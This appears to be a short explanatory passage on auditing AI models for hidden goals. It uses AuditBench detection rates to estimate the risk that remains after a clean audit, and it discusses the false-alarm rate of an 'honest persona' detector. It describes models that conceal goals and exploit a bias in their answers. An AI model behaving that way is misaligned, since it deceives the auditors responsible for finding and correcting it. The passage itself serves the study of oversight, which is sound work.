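In AuditBench, the detection rate averaged 22% on the hardest models, while the best tool reached 87% on the easiest. With the same prior and false-alarm rate, the risk of a hidden goal after a clean audit would be 8.8% at a 22% detection rate and 1.6% at 87%. An audit that detected only 10% of hidden goals would be worthless, because it would raise alarms equally often on models with and without them.

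In practice, an auditor doesn't know which kind of model they are auditing. Suppose half of all hidden goals are easy to find and half are hard, and the audit finds 87% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones. A clean audit then leaves a 5.3% risk that the model has a hidden goal, and 86% of the goals the audit misses are the hard kind. A second clean result from the same audit would lower the risk only to 4.1%, even if the two results were independent for a given kind of goal. A different method that finds the hard kind would lower it much more.

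To judge a whole model from its flagged answers, an auditor has to account for false alarms. The honest persona wrongly flags 4.7% of clean answers, so it would flag about 47 of 1,000 answers from a harmless model. If a model exploited a bias in 5% of its answers, the persona would flag about 93 of 1,000. The auditor could tell these two models apart only by knowing the persona's false-alarm rate on the clean answers of the model being audited, and measuring that rate would require a set of answers already known to be clean.
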